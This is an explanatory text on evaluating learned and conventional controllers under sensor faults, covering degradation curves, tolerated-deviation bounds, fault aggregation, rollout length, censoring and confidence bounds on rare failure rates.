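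Tests with working sensors poorly predict how learned and conventional controllers will compare when sensors are faulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), the rankings of a conventional controller and several learned ones shifted markedly when all faced the same measurement noise and outside disturbances. The conventional controller still tracked its target best, but its control effort rose from 15.2 to 19.6, while the lowest effort among the learned controllers was 5.9. In hardware tests described in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), learned and conventional attitude controllers also ranked differently under sensor noise than under errors in the physical model.

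A comparison should include both the increase in failures caused by the fault and the total failure rate. If a fault raises a learned controller's failure rate from 1% to 6% and a PID controller's from 3% to 7%, the learned controller's rate rises more, but it is still the safer of the two.

### Three layers of error in a building

A faulty sensor can change many of a controller's decisions without doing much harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, separated these effects in a simulation of 20 building zones over 30 days. Carbon dioxide builds up when people are present. The controller, which follows a simple rule and is not learned, checks the last reading every 15 minutes and raises ventilation by 80% if it was at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). An oracle applies the same rule to the true concentration under the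 same occupancy, weather and noise.

The first layer is sensor error. The sensors drift at random, with a standard deviation of 6 ppm per day, so the typical error after 30 days is about 33 ppm (6 × √30), or about 260 ppm if the drift is eight times as large. The second layer is decision error, the share of steps at which the controller and the oracle choose different actions. The third is outcome error, the difference in air quality, energy use and comfort between the controller and the oracle.

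| Difference from the oracle | Normal drift | Eight times the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ (%) | 2.59 | 7.00 |
| of which unnecessary ventilation | 1.31 | 4.07 |
| of which missed ventilation | 1.29 | 2.94 |
| Time above 1,000 ppm (percentage points) | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Energy per 15 minutes (kWh) | +0.0002 | +0.011 |
| Comfort lost (points out of 100) | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Decision error nearly tripled, while outcomes barely moved. Air quality even improved slightly at the strongest drift, because unnecessary ventilation outnumbered missed ventilation.

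Saad Saoud also tested three sensor-driven controllers under 16 combinations of drift and missing readings, with drift up to four times normal and up to 20% of readings missing. Before the test, Saad Saoud set limits for a material difference from the oracle: 10% of decisions, two percentage points of time above 1,000 ppm, or one point of comfort. None of the 48 combinations crossed any of them. (The abstract gives the number as 8, which appears to be a slip.)

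The air was above 1,000 ppm for 48.2% of the time with no extra ventilation, compared with 41.3% for the oracle. The air-quality limit of two points was therefore generous, because a loss of that size would remove nearly 30% of the benefit of control. This does not affect the result, however, because the measured gaps were far smaller than the limits. Extra ventilation improved comfort by 11 points, and the strongest drift reduced it by less than a tenth of a point.

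The main reason is that the effect of a wrong decision fades quickly. Suppose the concentration is steady at 1,000 ppm, outdoor air is at 420 ppm, and the controller misses one 15-minute boost. The boost would have lowered the concentration to about 927 ppm, so missing it leaves the air 73 ppm higher. In the simulation, this difference shrinks by 28% every 15 minutes, to about 19 ppm after an hour. Unnecessary and missed boosts also partly cancel out, and many of the disagreements occur close to 1,000 ppm, where either choice is reasonable.

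One controller smoothed the sensor signal by taking the median of the last three readings. This raised its decision error to 6.31% at normal drift, because the median responds late when the concentration crosses the limit. It also made comfort slightly worse. The controller that used raw readings had a lower decision error, 4.45%, even with four times the drift.

### Systems with a cliff edge

Results from a slow-responding building are a poor guide to systems where a small further change turns a tolerable state into an irreversible one. In the insulin example at the start, a single false reading of 200 mg/dL sent a patient's glucose toward 60. That is one wrong decision among the 2,880 in a ten-day rollout, or 0.03%. Under the strongest drift, the building's controller made wrong decisions 200 times as often, with almost no effect.

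Insulin errors also don't cancel as ventilation errors do, because a controller cannot remove excess insulin once it has been delivered. Saad Saoud did not vary how fast the building responds, but notes that a constant bias might do more damage than random drift because it pushes every decision in the same direction.

*Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a much sharper response in a simulated fluid. A learned controller had to hold the energy of the flow at a target. The researchers corrupted only its measurements and used the same ten seeds for every condition. With clean measurements, the energy was off by 2.7%. Noise of 5 to 15% of the signal raised this error to 46–64%, and missing pixels raised it to 60–85%. When the controller instead had to reproduce a fixed flow pattern, the strongest noise increased the error less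 than fourfold.

The likely cause is a small readout that estimates the energy from the network's internal representation. The researchers had calibrated it only on clean data. Robustness on one task was therefore no evidence of robustness on the other, even in the same simulator.

### Robots with corrupted cameras

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used paired runs to test 14 learned controllers, all neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a simulated robot arm. Each network went through 8,000 pairs. The second run of a pair replays the first run's actions exactly until the arm comes near the object. Then one thing changes for the rest of the run, such as the target moving or the camera shifting.

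In 1,000 of the pairs, the change is a sensor fault that makes the camera images noisy and blocks part of them. The fault lowered the success rate by 17 to 68 percentage points, depending on the network. The success rate of one network, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3%.

The results for all eight kinds of change show how much depends on the choice of measure. Here are two of the networks:

| | MolmoAct2 | SmolVLA |
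|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeed in both runs | 5,091 | 916 |
| Pairs that fail only with the change | 1,336 | 1,170 |
| Pairs that fail only without it | 264 | 287 |
| Pairs that fail in both runs | 1,309 | 5,627 |
| Failure rate without the change (%) | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| Failure rate with the change (%) | 33.1 | 85.0 |
| Added failures (percentage points) | 13.4 | 11.0 |
| Risk ratio | 1.68 | 1.15 |
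| Share of successes lost (%) | 20.8 | 56.1 |

SmolVLA looks more robust on both added failures and the risk ratio, but only because it fails so often without the change that it has few successes to lose. The change makes it fail more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

The four counts can also show effects that cancel in the average. When the camera shifted, the success rate of a network called HiMem-WAM went from 72.5% to 72.6%, but the outcome differed in 133 of its 1,000 pairs, with 66 successes lost and 67 gained.

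In some pairs, the arm never gets near the object, so the change never happens. Zhang and colleagues kept these pairs in the results. Dropping them would score each network on a different set of tasks and remove many of the failures of networks that get stuck early. The change occurred in between 87.7% (SmolVLA) and 96.6% (MolmoAct2) of pairs.

Keeping untriggered pairs dilutes the measured effect. If both runs in an untriggered pair always end the same way, the change raises the failure rate by 12.6 percentage points for SmolVLA and 13.9 for MolmoAct2 in the pairs where it occurs. The gap between the two models is then 1.3 points, down from 2.4 when all pairs are counted. The same question arises in insulin tests when a rollout ends before the fault is due to start. The best solution is to score every assigned rollout and also report how many reached the fault.

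Zhang and colleagues then used 300 of the sensor-fault cases to test a repair. A program checked each image for noise and blocked areas and cleaned it if necessary before passing it to a network called X-VLA. With the fault, success rose from 40.7% to 47.7%. Without the fault, it barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.0%. The test without the fault matters because a repair that lowered success on clean images would also have narrowed the gap between the two conditions.

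The repair turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.0 to 11.3 points. If the same success rates had come from unrelated runs, the interval would have been about −1 to +15 points, too wide to show whether the repair helped. The study did not measure contacts or other safety violations, so a "failure" means an unfinished task, not necessarily harm.

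### Harm plotted against fault size

A degradation curve plots the outcome against fault size to show how quickly performance worsens as the fault grows, which testing a single fault size cannot show. Zhang and colleagues measured points for such a curve by shifting X-VLA's camera by a quarter, half or all of the original distance and angle. They also ran each case with the camera shifted from the beginning.

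| Size of the camera shift | 0 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, shift partway through (%) | 68.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 | 12.4 |
| Success, shift from the start (%) | 68.2 | 36.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The two conditions differ by 11 points at full size and by twice as much at half size, so a test at full size alone would have missed the larger difference.

The area under the curve condenses such a series into one number. For success rates S₁ to S_K at fault sizes z₁ to z_K, starting from zero:

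```
area = [ sum over k of ( S_k + S_(k+1) ) / 2 × ( z_(k+1) − z_k ) ] / z_K
```

The result is the average success rate over the whole range of sizes, which is 35% for the shift partway through and 20% for the shift from the start. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses this measure for robot arms. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, used a similar area measure for learned controllers with noisy observations in a pole-balancing task and a highway simulator, with 100 rollouts at each noise level. Training with noise brought the largest gains, and these controllers kept their noise-free performance even at high noise levels.

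Very different curves can have the same area. A controller with success rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 0% at four evenly spaced fault sizes has an area of 75%, and so does one with 90%, 75%, 75% and 60%, even though the first never succeeds under the largest fault. The area also depends on the largest fault size tested. If the camera test had ended at half the largest fault size, X-VLA's area would have been 50% instead of 35%.

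Another way to summarize the curve is by where it crosses a limit. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), which tests models that estimate one sensor's reading from others, reports the fault size at which a model becomes no better than always guessing the average. A similar measure for an insulin controller would be the sensor error at which it does no better than a fixed background dose. Beyond that point, the patient would be better off if the system stopped using the sensor.

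### The largest deviation a controller tolerates

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, turn this crossing point into a guarantee. They describe a sensor by its probabilities of giving each reading in each state. A deviation of size δ may change any of these probabilities by up to δ, so with δ = 0.1, a sensor that is right 99% of the time could be right only 89% of the time. V is the controller's value, meaning its expected total reward, and Δ is the largest loss of value that the designer accepts. The tolerated deviation is then:

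```
δ* = the largest δ for which
     V(normal sensor) − V(worst sensor within δ of normal) ≤ Δ
```

Kraske and colleagues find δ* by bisection. They first check 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. If the worst-case loss there is too large, δ* lies below 0.5 and they check 0.25. Otherwise, they check 0.75. Each step halves the remaining interval, so 24 steps locate δ* to within one ten-millionth.

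This works because the worst-case loss cannot shrink as δ grows. Every sensor within 0.1 of normal is also within 0.2, so a larger δ only adds candidates for the worst sensor.

The method has a fixed variant, in which the faulty sensor's error probabilities stay the same throughout the run, and a history-dependent variant, in which they can change with what has happened so far. In a simple example that shows the difference, a rover can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures grain size and then texture, both imperfectly.

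Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should stay out. If it has correctly measured "large", misreading the texture as smooth is dangerous. If it has wrongly measured "small", correctly reading the texture as angular sends it into the sand. A fixed fault that makes "smooth" more likely therefore increases the danger in the first case and reduces it in the second, while a history-dependent fault can increase it in both. So with an accepted loss of 10%, the rover tolerates a smaller deviation under history-dependent faults (0.1006) than under fixed ones (0.1078).

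The history-dependent result is never larger than the fixed one, so it is a safe lower limit for both. It is also easier to compute, because its computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while that of the fixed variant can grow exponentially.

The tolerated deviation can distinguish controllers that look equally good with a normal sensor. In one case study, two inspection rules for manufactured parts both wrongly accept about one part in 100. The first relies on a 99% accurate machine, and the second was designed for one that is about 90% accurate. The second rule tolerates much more measurement error before the share of bad parts becomes unacceptable.

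The guarantee requires a complete model of the system and a controller with a limited number of memory states. A neural network that reads 48 glucose values does not fit this description. The method also assumes that a faulty sensor never gives a reading that a working sensor could not give in the same state, so it does not cover many stuck values and large biases.

Testers could still apply bisection to a neural network with ordinary rollouts, for example to find the largest glucose bias at which the failure rate stays below 1%. But a larger fault is not always more harmful. One of Saad Saoud's controllers discards any reading that jumps by more than 800 ppm, so it would reject a sudden error of 900 ppm but accept one of 700 ppm. A bisection that tested 900 ppm first could pass the controller without ever trying 700 ppm. It is safer to test a range of fault sizes first and use bisection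 only where the harm clearly grows with the size of the fault.

### Adding up different faults

A curve covers one type of fault, while a test suite contains many. Suppose two insulin controllers have the following failure rates, and the second column shows how often each fault occurs among all faults:

| Fault condition | Share of faults (%) | Controller A fails (%) | Controller B fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
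| Small bias | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| Dropout | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Drift | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Stuck value | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| **Plain average** | | **4.0** | **5.0** |
| **Frequency-weighted average** | | **2.0** | **1.5** |
| **Worst condition** | | **12** | **7** |

The plain average favors controller A, and the other two summaries favor controller B.

A plain average treats all conditions as equally common, which they rarely are. The result also depends on how the tester divides up the conditions. If the suite contained a second stuck-value condition with the same failure rates as the first, the averages would be 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B, and the ranking would reverse. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) proposes a score of this kind for models that interpret fusion experiments. The score divides the error on clean data by the error under each fault and averages the results with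 equal weight. Because every term is relative to the model's own clean error, a model that is poor under all conditions can get a perfect score.

The frequency-weighted average is the right summary for estimating how many patients a controller will harm, provided that the frequencies are accurate. In this example, B has the better average only if small biases make up more than 80% of faults (with the other three in the same proportions). Testers seldom know such figures well, as the recall data for insulin systems show. Healthy operation also needs its own row and weight, since the drone filter may have caused extra near-collisions even when positions were accurate.

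When a score combines several kinds of harm, the weights can also affect the ranking. Saad Saoud combined air quality, energy and comfort into one score using five sets of weights. The controller with smoothed readings ranked first under three sets, the controller with raw readings under one, and no extra ventilation under the set that favored saving energy.

Scoring a controller by its worst result across the tested conditions does not require knowing how often each fault occurs, and good results on many mild faults cannot offset a fatal one. Windmann and colleagues report worst-case loss relative to clean data alongside absolute errors, because a forecaster that performs badly on all data could look robust on the relative measure alone. But a worst-case score covers only the conditions the tester included. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement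 Learning* (2026) found that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to others, even when both affect the same part of the system.

The worst observed rate also tends to be too high, because it partly reflects bad luck. If 16 fault conditions all had a true failure rate of 5% and the tester ran 100 rollouts of each, the highest observed rate would typically be about 9%. Rerunning the condition that looked worst with new evaluation seeds gives a fairer estimate of its failure rate.

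## How long should a test rollout run?

A failure rate also depends on how long the rollouts last, since a longer rollout gives the controller more time to fail. Fox and colleagues saw this with RL-Trans, their insulin controller adapted from another patient. It failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day rollouts (0.22%), but in only 5 three-day rollouts (about 0.05%). They concluded that longer rollouts have a higher failure rate and recommended testing with many long ones. The higher rate per rollout doesn't mean that patients were in more danger on the ninth day than on the first.

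### Failures per day

The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given no failure so far. If it stays constant at λ per day, the chance of a failure within T days is 1 − exp(−λT). The ten-day result gives λ, which then predicts the three-day result:

```
ten days:    1 − exp(−10λ) = 20 / 9,000,  so λ = 0.000222 per day
three days:  1 − exp(−3λ)  = 0.00067
expected:    9,000 × 0.00067 = 6 failures
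```

If the failure rate were constant, we would expect about six failures in three days, and Fox and colleagues observed five. When the expected number is six, chance alone produces five or fewer 45% of the time. The ten-day test had one failure per 4,500 patient-days and the three-day test had one per 5,400, so the daily failure rate was about the same.

The data do not prove that the hazard was constant either. If the three-day figures describe the first three days of the same ten-day rollouts, then 15 of the 20 failures came in the last seven days. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the daily hazard in those seven days runs from less than half to about 4.5 times the hazard of the first three days. If a few bad controllers caused most of the failures, the uncertainty is even larger.

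At a constant hazard of one failure per 4,500 days, the same controller could have any of these failure rates:

| Rollout length | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a failure (%) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 7.8 |

A failure rate is hard to interpret without the rollout's duration. In adolescents, Timms and colleagues' learned controller had about 70 times the failure rate of RL-Scratch, but its rollouts lasted one day and RL-Scratch's lasted ten, so its failure rate per day was about 700 times as high. Different failure thresholds still distort this ratio, and the learned controller's daily rate would fall in longer rollouts if many of its one-day failures came from difficult starting glucose levels.

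The same conversion can make an alarming figure look better. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated accident probabilities for automated cars over up to 9,100 hours of driving. In one scenario, the chance of an accident exceeds 3% by the end, which they say seems to indicate poor safety. This is a rate of about 3.4 accidents per million hours. They put the rate for an average human driver in Germany at 10 per million hours, which would give an 8.7% chance over the same period. The comparison somewhat favors the automated car, because the model leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid.

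Rates per day suit dangers that are always present, but they can mislead when a test injects a single fault. Suppose a sensor fault kills 2% of simulated patients within a day, on top of a background hazard of one death per 4,500 days. A ten-day rollout then has a failure rate of 2.2%, or 0.22% per day, while a 30-day rollout has a failure rate of 2.7%, or 0.09% per day. The fault is equally dangerous in both, but the longer test includes 20 more days with only the background hazard, which lowers the average. For a single fault, the tester should report failures per fault within a stated time after the fault begins.

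### Longer rollouts have lower minimums

Minimum values also depend on duration. Suppose a patient's lowest glucose each day follows a normal distribution with a mean of 80 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 12, and the days are independent. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, the chance of dipping below 54, the boundary of severe hypoglycemia, is:

```
one day:   Φ( (54 − 80) / 12 ) = Φ(−2.17) = 1.5%
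ten days:  1 − (1 − 0.015)^10  = 14%
```

| Rollout length | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lowest glucose (mg/dL) | 80 | 70 | 62 | 55 |
| Rollouts that dip below 54 (%) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 37 |

The controller is the same in every column, so if one study reports an average minimum glucose of 70 mg/dL over three days and another reports 62 over ten, their controllers could be equally good.

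Real days are not independent. For example, a patient with a badly set background dose tends to go low every night. If the daily minimums were perfectly correlated, a patient who stayed above 54 on the first day would do so every day, and the ten-day figure would still be 1.5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two days of a rollout, the figure would be about 9.5%. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of low days, but it concentrates them in fewer rollouts.

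Lasting differences between patients also make the hazard seem to fall over time, because the most vulnerable fail first. Suppose 10% of patients have a 5% chance of failure each day and the rest have none. The failure rate on the first day is 0.5%. If this rate stayed constant, 14% of patients would fail within 30 days, but only 7.9% do, because the rate drops as vulnerable patients fail. Short tests can therefore overestimate long-run failures, though they can also miss failures that build slowly.

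Averages become more precise with length, though more slowly than the number of readings suggests. Camerlingo, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *An analytical approach to determine the optimal duration of continuous glucose monitoring*, derived the error in a patient's measured time below 70 mg/dL. For n readings, a true share p of time spent low, and a correlation α between successive readings (each scored as low or not low), the standard deviation of the error is:

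```
√{ p(1 − p)/n × [ 1 + 2α/(1 − α) + (2α/n) × (αⁿ − 1)/(1 − α)² ] }
```

They set p to 4.3% and α to 0.917, based on recordings of 148 people with type 1 diabetes. The standard deviation is then 5.6 percentage points after one day, 1.8 after ten and 1.0 after thirty. If successive readings were independent, it would be only 0.4 after ten days. Low readings come in runs, so ten days' 2,880 readings carry about as much information as 125 independent ones.

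Their paper also shows that comparing a short test with a longer recording that contains it can make the test look long enough when it isn't. An expert panel had recommended 14 days of monitoring, based on a study that compared short stretches of data with the three-month recordings containing them. Agreement always improves as the stretch covers more of the recording, and the apparent error reaches zero when the two are the same length. Camerlingo and colleagues propose keeping the stretch below 20% of the recording. A tester with a simulator can avoid the overlap by comparing ten-day rollouts with separate, longer ones.

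### What sets the minimum length

A rollout for a fault test has to cover four periods:

```
length = settling time + latest fault start + longest fault + follow-up
```

Settling time lets the effects of the artificial starting state fade. The follow-up after a fault has to cover the system's slowest response, any delayed harm, and recovery. For the learned insulin controller, that means the four hours that false readings stay in its memory, plus several more for the last affected dose to act. A full day of follow-up also shows how the patient copes with the next meals and the next night. If the system settles for one day, the fault can start at any hour of the second day and last up to 12 hours, and the follow-up lasts a day, the rollout needs 24 + 24 + 12 + 24 = 84 hours. A three-day rollout would cut the follow-up short for faults that end after the second day.

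Slow drift can require much more time. In Saad Saoud's building simulation, a ten-day test would have ended with a typical sensor error of about 19 ppm, compared with 33 ppm after the full 30 days. Testers can save time by starting with a sensor that has already drifted, but this replaces a gradual error with a sudden one. A controller that adapts to its readings may respond differently to a sudden error, so at least some rollouts should include the whole drift.

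Time should be counted from the start of the fault, not from the start of the rollout. In a 12.5-hour run, the length used in the *KnowSafe* grid, a fault that begins after two hours leaves 10.5 hours in which harm can appear, while one that begins after ten hours leaves 2.5. If patients typically reach their lowest glucose four hours after the fault begins, the late fault will look safer only because the simulation stopped too soon. Giving every fault the same follow-up time removes this difference. The fault-free run of each pair should be scored over the same hours.

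### Rollouts cut off by the time limit

Sometimes equal follow-up is impossible, for example because old results come from runs of a fixed length. A rollout that reaches its time limit without failing is right-censored, which means that its true survival time is known only to exceed the observed time (*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, 2026).

A survival curve, which shows the share of rollouts that have not failed by each time t, can use such incomplete rollouts. The standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) applies to the lifetimes of machines:

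```
S(t) = product over failure times t_j ≤ t of ( 1 − d_j / n_j )
```

Here d_j is the number of rollouts that fail at time t_j, and n_j is the number still under observation just before t_j. Suppose a tester injects a fault in 100 rollouts and follows half of them for up to 12 hours and the other half for up to four. Four rollouts fail at hour 3, two from each half. At hour 4, the time limit cuts off the 48 survivors in the four-hour half, leaving 48 under observation. Six of these fail at hour 6.

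| Treatment of the 48 cut-off rollouts | Calculation | Failure rate within 12 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 10 / 100 | 10 |
| Drop them | 10 / 52 | 19 |
| Use them until they were cut off | 1 − (96/100) × (42/48) | 16 |

The third figure is correct if the cut-off rollouts were as likely to fail later as the others. But if, for example, the rollouts with little follow-up are those whose faults began at 3 a.m., and patients are more vulnerable at night, the curve will understate the danger.

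The restricted mean survival time, a common summary of the curve, is the average time without failure up to a fixed limit. It equals the area under the curve, here 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.96 + 6 × 0.84, or 10.9 hours out of 12. It is a poor main result for a safety test because a loss of about one hour sounds mild even though 16% of patients have died.

### A time limit is not a failure

*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for simulated reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes rollouts that end because of the state reached ("termination") from those that end because of elapsed time ("truncation"). It applies a time limit by default, so testers who don't choose a duration may be using one that a developer chose for another purpose.

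The distinction also affects training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a controller trained only to maximize reward up to a fixed limit may take more risks as the limit approaches. An insulin controller could give a large dose in the last hour and avoid the penalty because the resulting low blood sugar comes after the limit. For tasks that are meant to continue, the paper recommends including an estimate of future reward when a training rollout ends at a time limit, but not when it reaches a true ending such as a crash. Fox and colleagues trained on rollouts of 20 simulated days and found that using rollouts that were too short could produce dangerous controllers.

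In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) count the falls of simulated walking robots, and they never count reaching the 1,000-step limit as a fall. They also give each training method the same total number of steps on a given robot, so a method doesn't get fewer steps because its robot falls early and restarts often. They treat training runs that never reach the target reward as right-censored rather than dropping them, which would make a method with many unsuccessful runs look better.

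Scoring a timeout as if it were a measured time can distort an average. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robot navigation, scores a robot that fails to reach its goal at the limit of 3,600 seconds, which explains one method's poor average. If a robot takes 300 seconds in nine runs and times out in the tenth, its average is 630 seconds. Doubling the limit would raise the average to 990 seconds, even if the robot behaved the same way.

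A failure that ends an episode early can also prevent a different kind of failure. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow a person through a crowd. An episode could end because the robot lost the person, after which it could no longer hit anyone. After further training, the robot followed more persistently, and collisions rose from 11.0% to 13.8% of episodes. In one matched run, 50 fewer episodes ended because the robot lost the person, and 51 more ended in a collision.

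Of the 99 episodes that newly ended in collision after training, 69 had previously ended normally and only 30 had ended with a lost target, so collisions did not simply replace lost targets. Many of these changes may be due to chance, since 24% of episodes ended differently after training, and 22 to 25% did when Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with an unchanged controller. The overall rise in collisions is better supported, because it appeared in all five training runs.

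In a sensor-fault test, a controller can have few collisions because it stops operating early. For example, a drone that lands whenever its position signal fails will not collide an hour later. Landing may be the right response, but the tester should report the share of rollouts that have ended in each outcome, such as collision or landing, at each point in time, so that readers can distinguish safe operation from early shutdown.

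### Many short rollouts or a few long ones

With a fixed simulation budget, longer rollouts mean fewer rollouts. If the hazard is constant and failures are rare, rollout length hardly affects the expected number of ordinary failures. At one failure per 4,500 days, 90,000 simulated days produce about 20 failures whether they are split into 9,000 ten-day rollouts or 90,000 one-day rollouts. When failures are common, long rollouts lose simulated time because each failure ends its rollout early. At a hazard of 0.1 per day, a ten-day rollout lasts 6.3 days on average, so the tester should divide the number of failures by the days actually simulated.

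The difference is large for faults. The following table assumes 1,000 simulated days, one day to settle, one fault per rollout at the start of the second day, and a true failure rate of 5% per fault.

| Design | Faults tested | Standard error of the failure rate (percentage points) | Time after the fault begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rollouts of 2 days | 500 | 1.0 | 1 day |
| 100 rollouts of 10 days | 100 | 2.2 | 9 days |
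| 20 rollouts of 50 days | 20 | 4.9 | 49 days |

Short rollouts are better for brief faults whose harm appears within a day. They also cover more starting conditions and can run in parallel. But no number of two-day rollouts will reveal a failure that takes a week to develop. A sensible plan is to use most of the simulation time for rollouts just long enough to cover the fault and its follow-up, and the rest for a few much longer ones. If the long rollouts fail more often than expected from the short ones, the follow-up was too short or the hazard rises with time. The number of rollouts needed for a given precision must be calculated separately.

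Injecting several faults into each long rollout would use the time better, but insulin from one fault may still be active when the next begins. A cleaner method is to save the simulator's state partway through a long rollout and start many short rollouts from it. *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm. It restarts every controller from the same 384 saved moments at which an earlier controller was failing, and checks that the physical state is identical each time.

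### Horizons chosen after the results

The same robot study shows how much the choice of time limit, or horizon, can affect a comparison. Li and colleagues trained one network only on human corrections of the robot's mistakes and another on both corrections and ordinary demonstrations. They tested whether the networks could still do the original tasks from the beginning. They had planned a time limit of 1.1 times the average length of a human demonstration. After seeing results for several networks, they switched to a longer limit of 1,200 steps, which they were already using for recovery from mistakes.

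| Success from the beginning (%) | Planned limit | 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 33.6 | 43.9 |
| Trained on corrections only | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| Trained on the mixture | 2.7 | 27.5 |

The mixture leads by 13.5 percentage points with the longer limit and by 2.3 (before rounding) with the planned one. Li and colleagues had a reason to extend the limit, since the network trained only on corrections moved more slowly and 59 of its 61 successes came after the planned limit. They disclose when they made the change, report both results and label the comparison exploratory. If they had published only the result for the longer limit, readers could not have known that most of the advantage depended on the extension.

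Some rankings change even without a late decision. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, timed four networks controlling a real robot arm that moved objects between bins. GR00T led in the share of objects moved within 30 seconds, with 51% against 47% for OpenPI. OpenPI led in speed relative to a human operator, measured with a 240-second limit. No test could reliably separate the two, so neither ranking should carry much weight. Arkhangelskiy recommends publishing the whole curve of completion times, with timeouts treated as right-censored and unrecoverable failures as never finishing. For safety, a survival curve similarly shows the failure rate at any duration up to the longest tested. The tester should still name the main horizon in advance.

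### Carry-over between rollouts

Even a well-chosen duration gives misleading results if data carries over from the previous rollout. Lyu and colleagues found that the published test program for their person-following task did not fully reset between episodes. Old camera frames, the last action and the last planned path could remain in the controller's memory. Clearing them changed results by several percentage points in the two harder versions of the task, about as much as the differences researchers use such tests to measure.

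If state carries over between rollouts, a fault in one could affect later rollouts that are supposed to be fault-free. A false glucose reading of 200 mg/dL at the end of one rollout could stay in the learned insulin controller's memory for the first four hours of the next. If a PID controller keeps its accumulated distance from the target between rollouts, an error from one patient could affect the doses of every later patient. The fault-injection program also has state, so a sensor that is down when one rollout ends could still be down when the next begins.

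When a rollout starts from a saved state, the controller's memory has to match the patient's history up to that moment. If the tester restores a patient at noon but gives the controller an empty memory, the test includes a second fault, the loss of four hours of data.

Testers can check for carry-over by running a rollout twice with the same seeds, once in a newly started program and once after a rollout with a severe fault. If the simulator is deterministic, the two results should be identical. In the person-following task, they would differ even without carry-over because the graphics processor's calculations vary slightly from run to run. For that task, testers would have to repeat both versions many times and compare their averages.

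## How many random seeds and rollouts are enough?

A small set of rollouts can miss every failure, even when the rollouts are long. Fox and colleagues found that RL-Trans, the adapted insulin controller, failed in 0.22% of rollouts across all 100 evaluation seeds. It failed in none of the 450 rollouts from the first five seeds (5 evaluation seeds × 3 training seeds × 30 patients), which covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

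A developer who had stopped there would have reported a perfect record. At a failure rate of 0.22%, that outcome was quite likely:

```
chance of no failure in 450 rollouts = (1 − 20/9,000)^450 = 0.37
```

### What a clean record rules out

The reasoning used earlier for the single worst minimum also applies to failure rates. If the true rate is p, N independent rollouts all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The highest rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

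```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)
        p ≈ 3 / N        since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Statisticians call the last line the rule of three. For 450 rollouts without a failure, the bound is 0.66%, three times the 0.22% failure rate in the full test. The five-seed result was therefore consistent with both the 0.22% rate and a rate of zero.

When some rollouts fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning. For k failures in N rollouts, its 95% limits are:

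```
upper limit:  the p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time
lower limit:  the p at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time
```

For RL-Trans, with 20 failures in 9,000 rollouts, the interval runs from 0.14% to 0.34%. The familiar alternative, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are rare. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero, so this method would give a failure rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty, even after a single successful rollout.

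Even 9,000 rollouts are too few for some comparisons. In the same test, PID failed about 11 times and RL-Scratch about 6 times. If the two were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur a third of the time. Paired runs can make such comparisons more precise, but there would still be very few failures to compare.

The next table shows how many rollouts a tester needs to support a claim with 95% confidence, rounded to three figures.

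| Failures observed | Rate below 1% | Rate below 0.1% | Rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,290 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

At ten days per rollout, 30,000 rollouts come to about 820 simulated years. Methods such as importance sampling, which steer the simulation toward failures, can reduce the number of rollouts needed. Each bound applies only to rollouts of the length tested.

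### Twenty rollouts per patient

The later insulin study, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, reports no failures in 20 ten-day rollouts for each of 30 patients. It describes this as slightly better than the 2020 study's failure rate of around 0.1%, but notes that its own test was smaller.

The results do not support that ranking. After 600 rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.5%, and a controller with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through all 600 without a failure 55% of the time. For any single patient, 20 rollouts without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14%, at the same confidence level.

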